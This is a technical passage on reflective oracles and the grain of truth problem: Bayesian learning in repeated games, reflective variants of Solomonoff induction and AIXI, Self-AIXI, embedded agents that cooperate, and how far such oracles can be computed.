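1. Take any deterministic strategy s in the matcher's class. Its evil twin is the strategy for the mismatcher that works out what s will play and does the opposite. It is in the mismatcher's class because it only relabels the moves of s.
2. If the matcher played s against the evil twin, it would lose every round. By assumption it would also learn to predict this.
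3. The matcher would then see that flipping a coin is better than continuing with s. So s is not a best response to the matcher's belief.
4. If a randomising strategy were a best response, so would be every deterministic strategy that uses only moves it might make. The class contains such a strategy, and step 3 rules it out.

The later paper extends the theorem to players who randomise and choose only approximately best responses. The extension requires a stronger version of the condition in step 4, which Wyeth and colleagues call purity. Under this stronger version, the deterministic strategy may use only moves that the randomising strategy plays with more than some fixed probability.

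The theorem does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defection is always better in a single round, so it does not conflict with the grim-trigger example. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) also argues that Nachbar requires too much. For play to converge to equilibrium, players only need to be capable of learning to predict optimal play, not every strategy in the class. This weaker requirement is compatible with best responses in many of the games Nachbar considers, including coordination games.

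### Foster and Young's random payoffs

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) makes no assumptions about classes of strategies. Foster and Young start with a two-player game such as Matching Pennies, in which the players' interests are exactly opposed and every equilibrium gives positive probability to every move. Before play begins, they add to each payoff a small random number drawn from a continuous distribution. Each player sees only its own payoffs.

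They prove that if these changes are small enough, then for almost all payoffs at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not come close to equilibrium. This holds for any method of learning from observed moves and any discount factor below 1. A player counts as learning to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts tends to 0, so it can still make occasional bad forecasts.

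The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. Suppose the mismatcher gets 1 + ω for playing tails against heads, and 1 for playing heads against tails. If it thinks its opponent will play heads with probability x, it expects x(1 + ω) from tails and 1 − x from heads. It is indifferent only if x = 1/(2 + ω). For example, a forecast of 0.48 makes it indifferent only if ω is exactly 1/12.

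The forecast depends on the history of play, and only finitely many histories are possible after any given number of rounds, so only countably many values of ω could ever make the mismatcher indifferent. If ω is drawn from a continuous distribution, it has probability 0 of being one of them. The same is true of the matcher's payoffs, so with probability 1 both players always choose a definite move. But two players of Matching Pennies cannot both predict each other's definite moves and respond optimally.

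Players who care about the future could use more complicated strategies, so Foster and Young need a longer proof. Each player can secure a payoff close to 0 by flipping a coin, and the two payoffs add up to nearly 0. If both players forecast well, neither can expect to gain much, so neither can be predictable enough for the other to exploit. Both must therefore randomise for many rounds in a row. This requires them to be exactly indifferent between courses of play, which again has probability 0.

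An outside observer might not notice the failure. In fictitious play, each player responds to the frequencies of the other's past moves. In Matching Pennies, these frequencies approach one half even if neither player ever randomises.

### Strategies that share a reflective oracle

Wyeth and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with the class of all strategies that a probabilistic Turing machine can run using one fixed reflective oracle. The machine reads the history of play and outputs a move. If it might fail to halt, the oracle's completion supplies the missing probabilities, so every machine defines a strategy, and a program can list all the strategies by listing the machines. The class includes every strategy that is computable without the oracle.

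It also contains a best response to any opponents in the class, provided the game is computable:

1. The oracle allows a program to estimate, as precisely as it likes, how likely the opponents are to make each move.
2. The program can then estimate the value of each of its own moves by looking a limited distance ahead. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the rounds after the next 44 together carry less than 1% of the total weight.
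3. To choose between two moves, the program makes a single oracle query, as in the one-shot game, and plays the answer.

A player can represent uncertainty about its opponent's strategy by giving the strategies in the class computable weights that add up to 1. The weighted mixture forecasts a move by averaging the strategies' forecasts, with more weight on those that have predicted well so far. A program with the oracle can estimate this average and choose each move with the forecast probability, so the mixture is also a strategy in the class.

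Some common priors favour simpler programs and are harder to handle. A program can approximate their weights from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is, and the weights add up to less than 1. As a result, after dividing by the mixture's probability for the earlier moves, a program can no longer approximate the result from below.

Wyeth and colleagues therefore construct a program Q that uses its own probabilities in the division. Let S(h) be the weighted sum, over all strategies, of the probability each assigns to the player's moves in history h, given the opponents' moves. Let Q(h) be the probability that Q assigns to the same moves after completion, and let ha be h followed by move a.

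1. After history h, Q tries to play a with probability S(ha)/Q(h). By the self-reference theorem, Q has its own code and can therefore use the oracle to estimate Q(h). This isn't circular, because Q(h) involves only earlier moves.
2. These probabilities may add up to less than 1. The oracle completes them, and this never lowers the probability of any move.
3. Q(ha) is therefore at least Q(h) × S(ha)/Q(h), which is S(ha).
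4. If a strategy has weight w, then S(ha) is at least w times the probability that the strategy gives to the same moves. So Q dominates every strategy in the class.

Each player can now use Q as its belief about every opponent. The player then has a best response in the class. Q dominates this response too, so the other players' beliefs contain a grain of truth about it.

### What the 2016 paper left unproved

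Leike and colleagues had already announced a solution in 2016. They constructed a class of environments with a dominating mixture and proved that players using Thompson sampling converge to equilibrium even if they do not know the game. They also suggested that reflective oracles would satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions in known games. According to Wyeth and colleagues, however, the 2016 paper neither proved this nor explicitly constructed the necessary class of strategies, and it incorrectly stated that all players must know that the others are Bayesian.

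Leike and Taylor also co-wrote the later paper, which supplies the missing class and proof. Its oracles also cover programs with more than two outputs, so its theorems can apply directly to games with many moves and observations.

The new theorem covers any infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. If every player uses the mixture as its belief about each of the others and plays the best response constructed above, then for every positive ε, play will with probability 1 eventually resemble that of an ε-Nash equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that the players can end up randomising, because a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. But that response may lie outside the class.

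### Repeated Matching Pennies

Suppose two such players have played Matching Pennies for a long time and now forecast each other's probabilities to within 0.01. For simplicity, assume they care only about the current round.

1. Suppose the matcher's forecast for the mismatcher is not exactly one half. The matcher then plays its better move with certainty.
2. The mismatcher gives this move a probability of at least 0.99, so it plays the other one with certainty.
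3. But the matcher chose its move because it thought the mismatcher was more likely to make the same one. Its forecast was therefore off by more than one half, which contradicts the assumption.
4. So the matcher's forecast is exactly one half, and the mismatcher's real probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51.
5. The mismatcher is randomising, so its own forecast must also be exactly one half. The matcher's probability of heads is therefore between 0.49 and 0.51 too.

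Wyeth and colleagues likewise conclude that players who give the future little weight approximately play the equilibrium of the single-round game.

The players' forecasts must be exactly one half, a kind of coincidence that Foster and Young show has probability 0. The oracle can produce it here because the mixture includes programs that may never halt, and the oracle has some freedom in how it completes them. Suppose programs with 60% of the weight together give heads a probability of 0.52, and programs that never halt have the other 40%. If the oracle completes the second group with a probability of 0.47 for heads, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.52 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.5.

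Foster and Young's theorem remains true. It concerns almost all payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, while Wyeth and colleagues allow only computable payoffs. There are only countably many computable payoffs, so a continuous distribution gives them a total probability of 0. So the new theorem does not show that players can learn to predict each other when their payoffs vary continuously, as people's tastes might.

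The oracle class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating purity. It satisfies the other conditions, because players can learn to predict every strategy in it, relabelling the moves of a strategy in the class gives another strategy in the class, and it contains best responses. To see why purity fails, we can list all the machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, a player can query the oracle about Tₜ's next move at threshold 1/2 and play the opposite of the answer. If Tₜ is deterministic, the player's move in round t is certain to differ from Tₜ's.

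Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one must at some point make a move that this player would never make. A randomising best response may likewise have no deterministic counterpart in the class, so step 4 of the evil-twin argument fails.

### When the players do not know the game

So far, each player has known the rules and its own payoffs. A Bayesian player that has to learn these too may never try the actions that would reveal them.

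Suppose a player gets 0.5 in every round unless it presses a button, which it can do only once. It believes the button has a 40% chance of raising its payoff to 1 forever and a 60% chance of lowering it to 0 forever. Pressing has an expected payoff of 0.4 per round, so a Bayesian player never presses. If the button would have raised the payoff, the player never learns this and gets half of what it could have had.

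Thompson sampling makes a player explore more. The player draws one hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts as if that hypothesis were true instead of averaging over all of them. After a number of rounds it updates its probabilities and draws again. In the example, each draw has a 40% chance of making the player press the button.

The player has to keep one hypothesis long enough to benefit from a plan, so it draws a new one only when the remaining rounds carry a small fraction of the weight they had at the last draw. With a discount factor of 0.9, this takes 7 rounds if the fraction is one half and 44 if it is 1%. The fraction shrinks towards 0 over time, so the player draws new hypotheses less and less often.

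In the theorem for unknown games, each player's hypotheses are all the environments that a program with the oracle can produce. At the start, a player need not know how many opponents it has, or even that it has any. The proof has four steps:

1. From one player's point of view, the game and the other players together form a single environment. A program with the oracle can reproduce it, so the player gives it positive weight.
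2. Thompson sampling is itself a strategy in the class if a program with the oracle can estimate the prior weights and they add up to 1. Step 1 therefore still holds when all the players use it.
3. A known result about single players shows that the expected difference between the payoff from Thompson sampling and the best available payoff tends to 0.
4. Large differences must therefore become rare. If the expected difference is 0.001, for example, the probability that it is 0.1 or more is at most 1%.

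For every positive ε, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. The strategies can also be limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate them.

This guarantee is limited because "the best available payoff" means the best that the player can still get from its current position. If the button in the example is the bad one, a player who presses it gets 0 forever, but counts as playing optimally from then on because no strategy could do better. Thompson sampling lets players learn about games where mistakes are permanent, but it doesn't stop them from making such mistakes.

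### Must everyone use the same oracle?

Both convergence theorems assume that the players share an oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify. They do think the grain of truth condition might be at least distantly plausible for humans. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do, and since that power is limited, their reasoning about one another's reasoning has to stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one model of how it might stop, but it does not explain why everyone's reasoning should stop in the same way.

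If two players have different oracles, each may find a best response that is not in the other's class. The second player may then give no weight to the first player's strategy, and then the proof of convergence no longer works. Ordinary computable strategies do not cause this problem, because they belong to the class for every reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the classes have anything else in common.

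A shared oracle also weakens the theorem as an explanation of how players reach equilibrium. Nachbar concluded that for players to both optimise and predict each other, much of the adjustment towards equilibrium has to happen before the game begins. Players with a shared oracle do not know each other's strategies at the start, but their beliefs are already compatible because the same oracle completes all of them. They can learn which strategies they face through repeated play, but they cannot acquire a common oracle that way.

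## Predictors that belong to the world they predict

The players in the previous section had to predict opponents who were predicting them. A predictor that is not playing a game faces the same problem when its forecasts influence what it forecasts, as a forecast of a bank run can. It then needs hypotheses about worlds that contain itself.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an idealised method for predicting any sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs that can output such a sequence. A program n bits long starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. The method predicts each bit using a weighted average of the programs' predictions.

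Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is an agent built on this method. At each step it acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It uses a Solomonoff mixture to predict how its environment will respond and picks the action with the highest expected discounted reward.

In *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) describe the two methods as the closest thing we have to a definition of optimal learning in the real world. But they see both as fundamentally flawed, because the environments each method considers cannot contain a system as powerful as the method itself.

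The mixture used in Solomonoff induction is in one sense among its own hypotheses, because a program can approximate from below the probability the mixture gives to any string. But a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, so it is only limit-computable, and an ordinary program cannot compute it and then react to it.

AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it is not limit-computable, although a version that comes within a fixed ε of the best expected reward is. AIXI's hypotheses do not include environments that contain another AIXI or the approximate version. Two AIXI agents that play each other therefore lack a grain of truth and are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

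An ordinary, deterministic oracle does not help, much as a halting oracle does not in Matching Pennies. Kusum explains that the class of hypotheses grows with the oracle, so the best predictor for that class remains uncomputable even with the oracle.

### A predictor among its own hypotheses

With a reflective oracle, the hypotheses are all the programs that can query the oracle. Some of them may never halt, so Fallenstein and colleagues first turn each program M into one that always produces a bit:

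1. Start with the threshold 1/2 and flip a fair coin.
2. If it lands heads, ask the oracle whether M outputs 1 with probability above the threshold, and output the answer.
3. If it lands tails, ask the same question, but use the answer to move the threshold up to 3/4 or down to 1/4. Flip again, and continue halving in this way.

If M's completion gives 1 a probability of 0.6, the oracle's successive answers are the binary digits of 0.6 (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ...). The procedure outputs the nth digit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so it outputs 1 with probability 0.6. It uses two coin flips on average.

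The predictor then picks one of these programs at random, with shorter programs more likely, and accepts it with the probability the program gives to the bits seen so far. If it rejects the program, it starts again. Once it accepts one, it outputs that program's next bit. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, "always 1" and "a fair coin", with equal weights, and the sequence so far is 111. The predictor accepts "always 1" every time it picks it, and accepts "a fair coin" one time in eight. The accepted program is therefore "always 1" with probability 8/9, and the predictor outputs 1 with probability 17/18, as Bayes' rule requires.

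Every step of this procedure halts with probability 1. The predictor is therefore a program that uses the oracle, which makes it one of its own hypotheses.

A world can now ask the oracle which bit the predictor considers more likely, and output the other one. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that someone could do this to a real predictor too. Their theorem says that the reflective predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in any world that a program with the oracle can produce, and this world is one of them. Suppose it has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰. Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, the next bit is certain and the forecast is off by more than one half. By dominance, this happens in at most 14 rounds on average, even if the sequence never ends. In all other rounds the forecast is exactly one half, which lets the oracle answer at random, so the world's bit is random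 too.

The same change to AIXI produces a reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses include worlds with other reflective AIXIs. If it learns that it is in such a world, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

This convergence theorem applies to worlds that a program with the oracle can reproduce in full, but a rule may cover only part of what the predictor sees. For example, each even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that any program could use. Similarly, a system that labels pictures has to predict each label but not which picture comes next.

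Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn that every even-numbered bit in a sequence repeats the bit before it. Kusum describes a sequence, due to Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, in which this rule holds and the predictor's own forecasts determine the odd-numbered bits. The predictor infinitely often gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. A normalised version, which rescales the forecasts to add up to 1, does learn computable rules of this kind if they are deterministic.

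The reflective predictor also learns them, and Kusum's proof relies on its membership of its own class:

1. Define a rival that is certain each even bit will repeat the one before. For the odd bits, it copies the reflective predictor's forecasts.
2. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so the rival is among the predictor's hypotheses. The predictor therefore dominates it, by a factor of 2⁻ᴮ, where B is the length of a description of the rule in bits, plus a constant.
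3. Take any sequence that obeys the rule, and compare the probabilities that the rival and the predictor give it. The odd bits contribute equal factors to both. An even bit contributes a factor of 1 to the rival's probability, and the predictor's forecast for the correct bit to the predictor's.
4. The product of the predictor's forecasts for the correct even bits is therefore at least 2⁻ᴮ, however long the sequence.

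If B is 100, the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less at most 100 times, and its forecasts for the even bits approach certainty. An opponent who chooses the odd bits after seeing the predictor's forecasts can make it predict them badly. But the rival does equally badly on the odd bits, so these losses cancel in step 3 and the limit on errors for the even bits stays the same. With ordinary Solomonoff induction, the argument fails at step 2 because no program can compute the forecasts the rival must copy.

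The general theorem allows a rule to set a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. Where the rule is silent, the limits are 0 and 1. Let dₜ be the distance between the forecast for bit t and the permitted range, which is 0 if the forecast lies inside it. If the true probabilities always respect the limits, then on average

2(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …) ≤ B ln 2.

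If B is 100, the squared distances add up to at most about 35, so the forecast falls outside the range by 0.1 or more in at most about 3,500 rounds on average. The limits must be computable, even if the true probabilities are not. In this proof, the rival moves each of the predictor's forecasts to the nearest permitted value.

The theorem also covers rules that involve chance, such as "each even-numbered bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9". Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether normalised Solomonoff induction learns such rules. Kusum answers this for the reflective predictor but leaves it open for normalised Solomonoff induction.

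### Calibration on every sequence

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match long-run frequencies. For example, of the bits it gives a probability of about 0.6 of being 1, about 60% should be 1. A Bayesian predictor always assigns probability 1 to being calibrated, but it may not be. Kusum proves that the reflective predictor is calibrated on every sequence, including one in which an opponent chooses each bit after seeing its forecast.

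The proof uses another rival, which adjusts the predictor's forecasts slightly. If 70% of the bits with a forecast of 0.6 turned out to be 1, a rival that assigned 0.7 to those bits would raise the ratio of its probability for the sequence to the predictor's by about 2% per bit. After some 3,200 such bits, the ratio would reach 2¹⁰⁰. If the predictor dominates this rival by a factor of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the error cannot continue beyond that number of bits.

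The theorem gives less weight to forecasts near the edge of a range than to those in the middle. With a sharp cutoff at one half, the result would be false, because an opponent could output 1 whenever the forecast is at most one half and 0 otherwise. Every forecast between 0.4 and 0.5 would then be followed by a 1. When the weight falls off gradually, these errors cancel against the opposite errors just above one half.

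Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In the world that always outputs the bit the predictor considers less likely, the predictor ends up calibrated by assigning each bit a probability of one half every time.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI evaluates an action by working out the best it could do afterwards in every possible future. In 2023, Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which instead predicts what it will actually do. It has one mixture over environments and another over its own possible policies, or strategies. For each action, it predicts the result of taking that action now and then behaving as the second mixture predicts, and it chooses the action with the best predicted result.

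Suppose the agent can either take a reward of 0.5, or open a door and then choose between a reward of 1 and nothing. AIXI opens the door. If Self-AIXI assigns only a 40% probability to choosing the 1, it values opening the door at 0.4 and takes the 0.5. Once it has learned that it picks the better option 90% of the time, it values opening the door at 0.9 and does so.

Each choice improves on the agent's predicted behaviour by one step. As the agent learns to predict these improved choices, its next choices improve on those, so planning one step ahead can approach full planning. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people plan in a similar way, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following. They also stress that the agent must update its self-model on the action it is considering, because that action is evidence about its policy and so about what it will do next.

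Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI. Their argument needs the mixture over policies to cover Self-AIXI's own policy, but they did not construct a class of policies for which it does. Wyeth and colleagues supply one, consisting of all the policies that a program with a reflective oracle can run. Some mixture dominates this class, and the class contains a Self-AIXI policy that uses that mixture. The environments may use the same oracle, which is easier to justify here than in games because a single agent uses it for its beliefs about itself and its surroundings. Wyeth and colleagues expect convergence results to hold even if the real environment does not use the oracle.

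Another gap in the convergence argument is its assumption that, roughly, an unusual action does not lead to situations where the agent's predicted behaviour is much further from optimal than usual. According to Wyeth and colleagues, nobody has shown that this holds for any combination of policies and environments, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that it is false for Solomonoff mixtures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) removes the need for the assumption by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. The modified agent provably comes close to optimal behaviour in the long run.

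### One model for the agent and its surroundings

In Self-AIXI, actions change only the agent's beliefs about itself, and percepts change only its beliefs about its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues call such agents "decoupled". An "embedded" agent instead has a single set of hypotheses, called universes, each of which produces both the agent's actions and its percepts. The agent's own actions can therefore change its beliefs about its environment, including any other agents there.

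Suppose an agent gives some policy a weight of 2⁻²⁰. With separate beliefs, the hypothesis that the agent and its opponent both follow this policy has a weight of 2⁻⁴⁰. A joint prior can give it a weight close to 2⁻²⁰, since it needs to describe the policy only once. The upper bound on total prediction error is proportional to the negative logarithm of this weight, so the joint prior cuts the bound by about half.

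Meulemans and colleagues use this saving, 20 bits here, to measure the "functional similarity" of agent and environment. The guarantee is weaker than with separate beliefs in universes where the players are less alike than expected under the joint prior, but on average over that prior, the joint prior's predictions are never worse. They also prove that a Solomonoff prior over universes always links the agent to its environment to some extent.

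### When similar agents cooperate

Such a link can make cooperation rational for an embedded agent. Meulemans and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Two embedded agents play repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially assigns probability α to its opponent following exactly the same deterministic policy, and otherwise treats the opponent's policy as an independent draw from the same distribution.

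Let c be the agent's current belief that the opponent is a copy. If the agent cooperates instead of defecting, its probability that the opponent cooperates rises by c. This rise adds 2c to the agent's expected payoff, and its own cooperation subtracts 1, so it cooperates when c is above one half.

The two agents are in fact copies, so their moves always match, and each match is evidence for the copy hypothesis. Let m be the prior probability that a policy from the distribution would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, c equals α/(α + (1 − α)m). This illustration uses invented values of m and sets α to 0.1.

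| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Belief that the opponent is a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | defect |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | defect |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 | defect |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.36 | defect |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.53 | cooperate |

The agents cooperate from the fifth round on, because each further match strengthens the belief. If m never fell below 0.2, they would defect forever. An opponent that always defects gains from this agent only once, in the fifth round, because the differing moves rule out the copy hypothesis and the agent defects in every later round.

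A causal agent with the same beliefs would never cooperate, even if it were certain that its opponent was a copy, for the same reason as in the one-shot game. The embedded agent also believes that its move has no effect on the opponent's, but it cooperates because its move is evidence about which universe it is in. Meulemans and colleagues chose this evidential rule partly because it makes cooperation possible. They add that it suits current AI prediction models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions.

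Whether the agents cooperate depends on α. Meulemans and colleagues defend a large α on grounds of simplicity, because a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good reason to expect some link between similar agents, but it does not show that the link is strong enough for cooperation in a particular game.

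Once the agents are almost certain to cooperate, they can no longer learn from experience what would follow a defection. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection. As ε shrinks to 0, the agent still believes that its opponent would defect if it did, so it cooperates. If it instead assigned the ε to defecting alone, it would expect a payoff of 3 from defecting. Both sets of beliefs fit a long history of mutual cooperation equally well. The embedded equilibrium described earlier avoids this ambiguity by assuming that all players know a distribution specifying how their policies depend on one another.

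The convergence theorems have similar limits. In a known repeated game, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth and never rule out any action eventually play best responses to nearly correct forecasts. Meulemans and colleagues call this a subjective embedded equilibrium. Their proof that play also approaches an embedded equilibrium requires all agents to have the same mixture. If the agents must also learn their payoffs, the subjective version excludes almost nothing, because any set of deterministic policies is an equilibrium under suitable beliefs about actions the agents never try.

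Decoupled agents can learn to cooperate too. Meulemans and colleagues give such an agent an extra hypothesis, with weight α, that the environment copies the agent's move in the same round. When α exceeds the same threshold as before, the agents converge to cooperation. They cooperate because they falsely believe that their moves cause their opponents' moves. Agents therefore don't need to be embedded to cooperate, but embedded agents can reach cooperation through a true belief.

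### An oracle for the predictor's own forecasts

An embedded agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth only if its hypotheses include universes with agents like itself. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter introduced in 2025, predicts actions and percepts jointly, but if it uses an ordinary Solomonoff mixture, its hypotheses still exclude its own behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem in two ways, by extending the reflective oracle to universes and by constructing an alternative, the reflective universal inductor.

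The inductor is a mixture of programs that can query an oracle about the inductor's own forecasts. Given a history x, a bit b and a number p, the oracle answers whether the inductor gives b a probability above p after x. The inductor's forecasts depend on the programs, whose behavior depends on the oracle's answers. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists.

The inductor's main advantage is how it treats programs that may never halt. It leaves out their missing probability, as ordinary Solomonoff induction does, whereas a reflective oracle distributes that probability in a partly arbitrary way and the result enters the mixture. This advantage is mostly conceptual, since Meulemans and colleagues note that a reflective oracle's completions do not affect the guarantees of accurate prediction in computable environments.

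In return, a program has to set a limit on its oracle queries for each bit before making any. An agent can then plan a chosen number of steps ahead, but not over an infinite future as it can with a reflective oracle.

For the class of hypotheses that use a reflective oracle, Kusum shows that an oracle about one well-chosen predictor can reveal as much as an oracle about every program, because that predictor's forecasts are enough to reconstruct all the hypotheses. The predictor stores information in its forecasts for histories that consist of some number of 1s followed by a single 0. After the nth such history, it predicts that the next bit is 1 with probability 1/3 + p/3, where p is the nth entry in a list of all the forecasts that all the hypotheses make. Tripling this probability and subtracting 1 recovers p. A sequence passes through at most one of these histories, so the stored information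 lowers the probability of any sequence by at most a factor of 3.

The inductor also requires all the agents that use it to share both an oracle and a prior, while agents with a reflective oracle can have different priors. This restriction provides the shared mixture that the theorem about embedded equilibria needs.

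## How far a reflective oracle can be computed

So far, the players and predictors have had a reflective oracle to query. Leike and colleagues note that no reflective oracle is computable. If one were, an ordinary program could use its answers at threshold 1/2 to predict every deterministic program that halts, which the diagonal argument rules out. An ordinary program can still find the answers to some finite sets of queries, and it can approximate all the answers in a weaker sense.

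### A finite set of queries becomes a game

Fallenstein and colleagues showed that reflective oracles produce Nash equilibria, and also proved a result in the other direction. For any finite set of n queries whose programs query the oracle only about one another, and each call it at most B times in a run, they constructed a game with n(2B + 1) players, each of whom chooses 0 or 1. Any Nash equilibrium of this game gives answers that are reflective on the whole set.

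Each query has one main player, B copy players and B auxiliary players. The probability that the main player chooses 1 is the probability that the oracle answers 1. Separate calls to the oracle are independent, so each copy player stands for one call and must choose 1 with the same probability as the main player. The auxiliary players' payoffs enforce this equality.

The liar machine with threshold 1/2 asks one query and calls the oracle once, so its game has three players:

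- The main player gets 1/2, the threshold, for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets whatever the liar would output if the copy player's choice were the oracle's answer.
- The copy player gets 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player.
- The auxiliary player gets 1 if it makes the same choice as the main player and the copy player does not.

| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Payoffs (main, copy, auxiliary) |
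|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Let x and y be the probabilities that the main player and the copy player choose 1.

1. The auxiliary player expects x(1 − y) from choosing 1 and y(1 − x) from choosing 0. The first is larger by x − y.
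2. If x were greater than y, the auxiliary player would always choose 1. The copy player would then do the same, so y would be 1 and could not be less than x. If x were less than y, both would always choose 0, which is also impossible. So y equals x.
3. The main player therefore expects 1 − x from choosing 1 and 1/2 from choosing 0. If x were below 1/2, it would always choose 1, and if x were above 1/2, it would always choose 0. Both are contradictions, so x is 1/2.

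This is the fair coin found earlier. If the main player gets 0.3 for choosing 0, the same steps give an answer of 0.7 for threshold 0.3.

The more elaborate liar S, which queries the oracle twice, needs a game with five players. Every payoff in the game is rational, but the answer, 1/√2, is irrational, so a program can only approximate it to a chosen accuracy or describe it as the solution of an equation.

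We can also turn a game into queries and turn those queries back into a game. In Matching Pennies between two agents with an oracle, each agent's program E runs the world twice and so calls the oracle twice. With n = 2 and B = 2, the new game has ten players.

Any algorithm for finding Nash equilibria will find the answers. In principle, Alfred Tarski's general method for solving finite systems of polynomial equations and inequalities always works, because the equilibrium conditions form such a system. But the games grow quickly. Ten queries with up to ten calls each need 210 players, and a payoff table like the one above would have about 10^63 rows.

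The method also requires the programs' queries to stay within a finite set. A predictor that considers every program as a hypothesis can lead to queries about anything, so no finite set is large enough for it.

### Approximating all the answers

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable by constructing guesses that converge to its answers. Wyeth and colleagues later gave a version of the construction in which every program has a single cutoff:

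1. **List the queries.** Each query is a finite text, so a program can list them all as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on.
2. **Form candidates.** A candidate at level k is a partial oracle. It gives an answer probability for each of the first k queries, chosen from the multiples of 1/2ᵏ. There are 3 candidates at level 1, 25 at level 2 and 729 at level 3.
3. **Run the programs.** Run each program in the first k queries for at most k steps, using the candidate's answers. If the candidate's probability for a query is a, the program receives 1 with probability a − 1/2ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − a − 1/2ᵏ (or 0 where these are negative). Otherwise it stops without an output. It also stops if it asks a query further down the list.
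4. **Reject inconsistent candidates.** Suppose M outputs 1 in this test with probability above p. The candidate must then answer 1 to (M, p) with certainty. If M outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, the candidate must answer 0. The answers about M must also fit a single cutoff, so they cannot rise as p rises, and at most one can be random.
5. **Extend the candidate.** Look for a candidate at the next level that passes its own test and changes each earlier answer by at most 1/2ᵏ⁺¹. If there is none, go back and try a different candidate at an earlier level.

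The test in step 3 uses a margin that makes it underestimate probabilities, so its results are lower bounds on the programs' output probabilities with the finished oracle. At the next level, the margin shrinks by 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ and no answer changes by more than that, so the lower bounds never fall.

The search can always continue, because a reflective oracle exists. At every level k, rounding that oracle's answers to the nearest multiples of 1/2ᵏ gives a candidate that passes the test. Each candidate has only finitely many extensions, so the search leaves every dead end after a finite time, and its choice at each level eventually stops changing. We use the fixed-point theorem only to prove that the search works.

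The limiting oracle is reflective. If M outputs 1 with probability above p when it uses this oracle, the lower bounds eventually exceed p too. From then on, every candidate that passes returns 1 on (M, p), and so does the limit.

Once the level k is large enough for the liar to finish, a candidate answer a for the liar with threshold 1/2 gives lower bounds of 1 − a − 1/2ᵏ on the probability of output 1 and a − 1/2ᵏ on the probability of output 0. The candidate passes only if a is within 1/2ᵏ of 1/2. At level 10 the remaining candidates are 511/1024, 512/1024 and 513/1024, and by level 20 the answer is within a millionth of 1/2.

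A program with more than two outputs has one cutoff per output, and the cutoffs must add up to 1. Wyeth and colleagues therefore add two conditions to the test. The smallest thresholds with answer 0, one for each output, must add up to at least 1, and the largest thresholds with answer 1, again one for each output, must add up to at most 1.

Leike and colleagues conclude from this result that every computable game, even one with infinitely many rounds, has limit-computable optimal strategies that form a Nash equilibrium. The reflective predictor is no harder to approximate in this sense than ordinary Solomonoff induction, whose forecasts, as Kusum notes, are also only limit-computable in general.

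### Why no one can tell when an answer is final

Suppose the liar's query is tenth on the list and the liar takes 1,000 steps to finish. The test gives no information about the liar's output until level 1,000, so the search may leave the answer at 0 until then, when the candidate fails. The levels after the tenth can together change the answer by at most 1/1024, so the search has to return to level 10 and choose again. Level 1,000 alone has about 10^301,030 candidates.

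In this case we know how long the liar takes, but there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. If there were, a program could run the search until its guess for any given query was within 1/3 of the final answer, close enough to tell 0 from 1. The program could then predict every ordinary program that halts, which, as we saw, is impossible.

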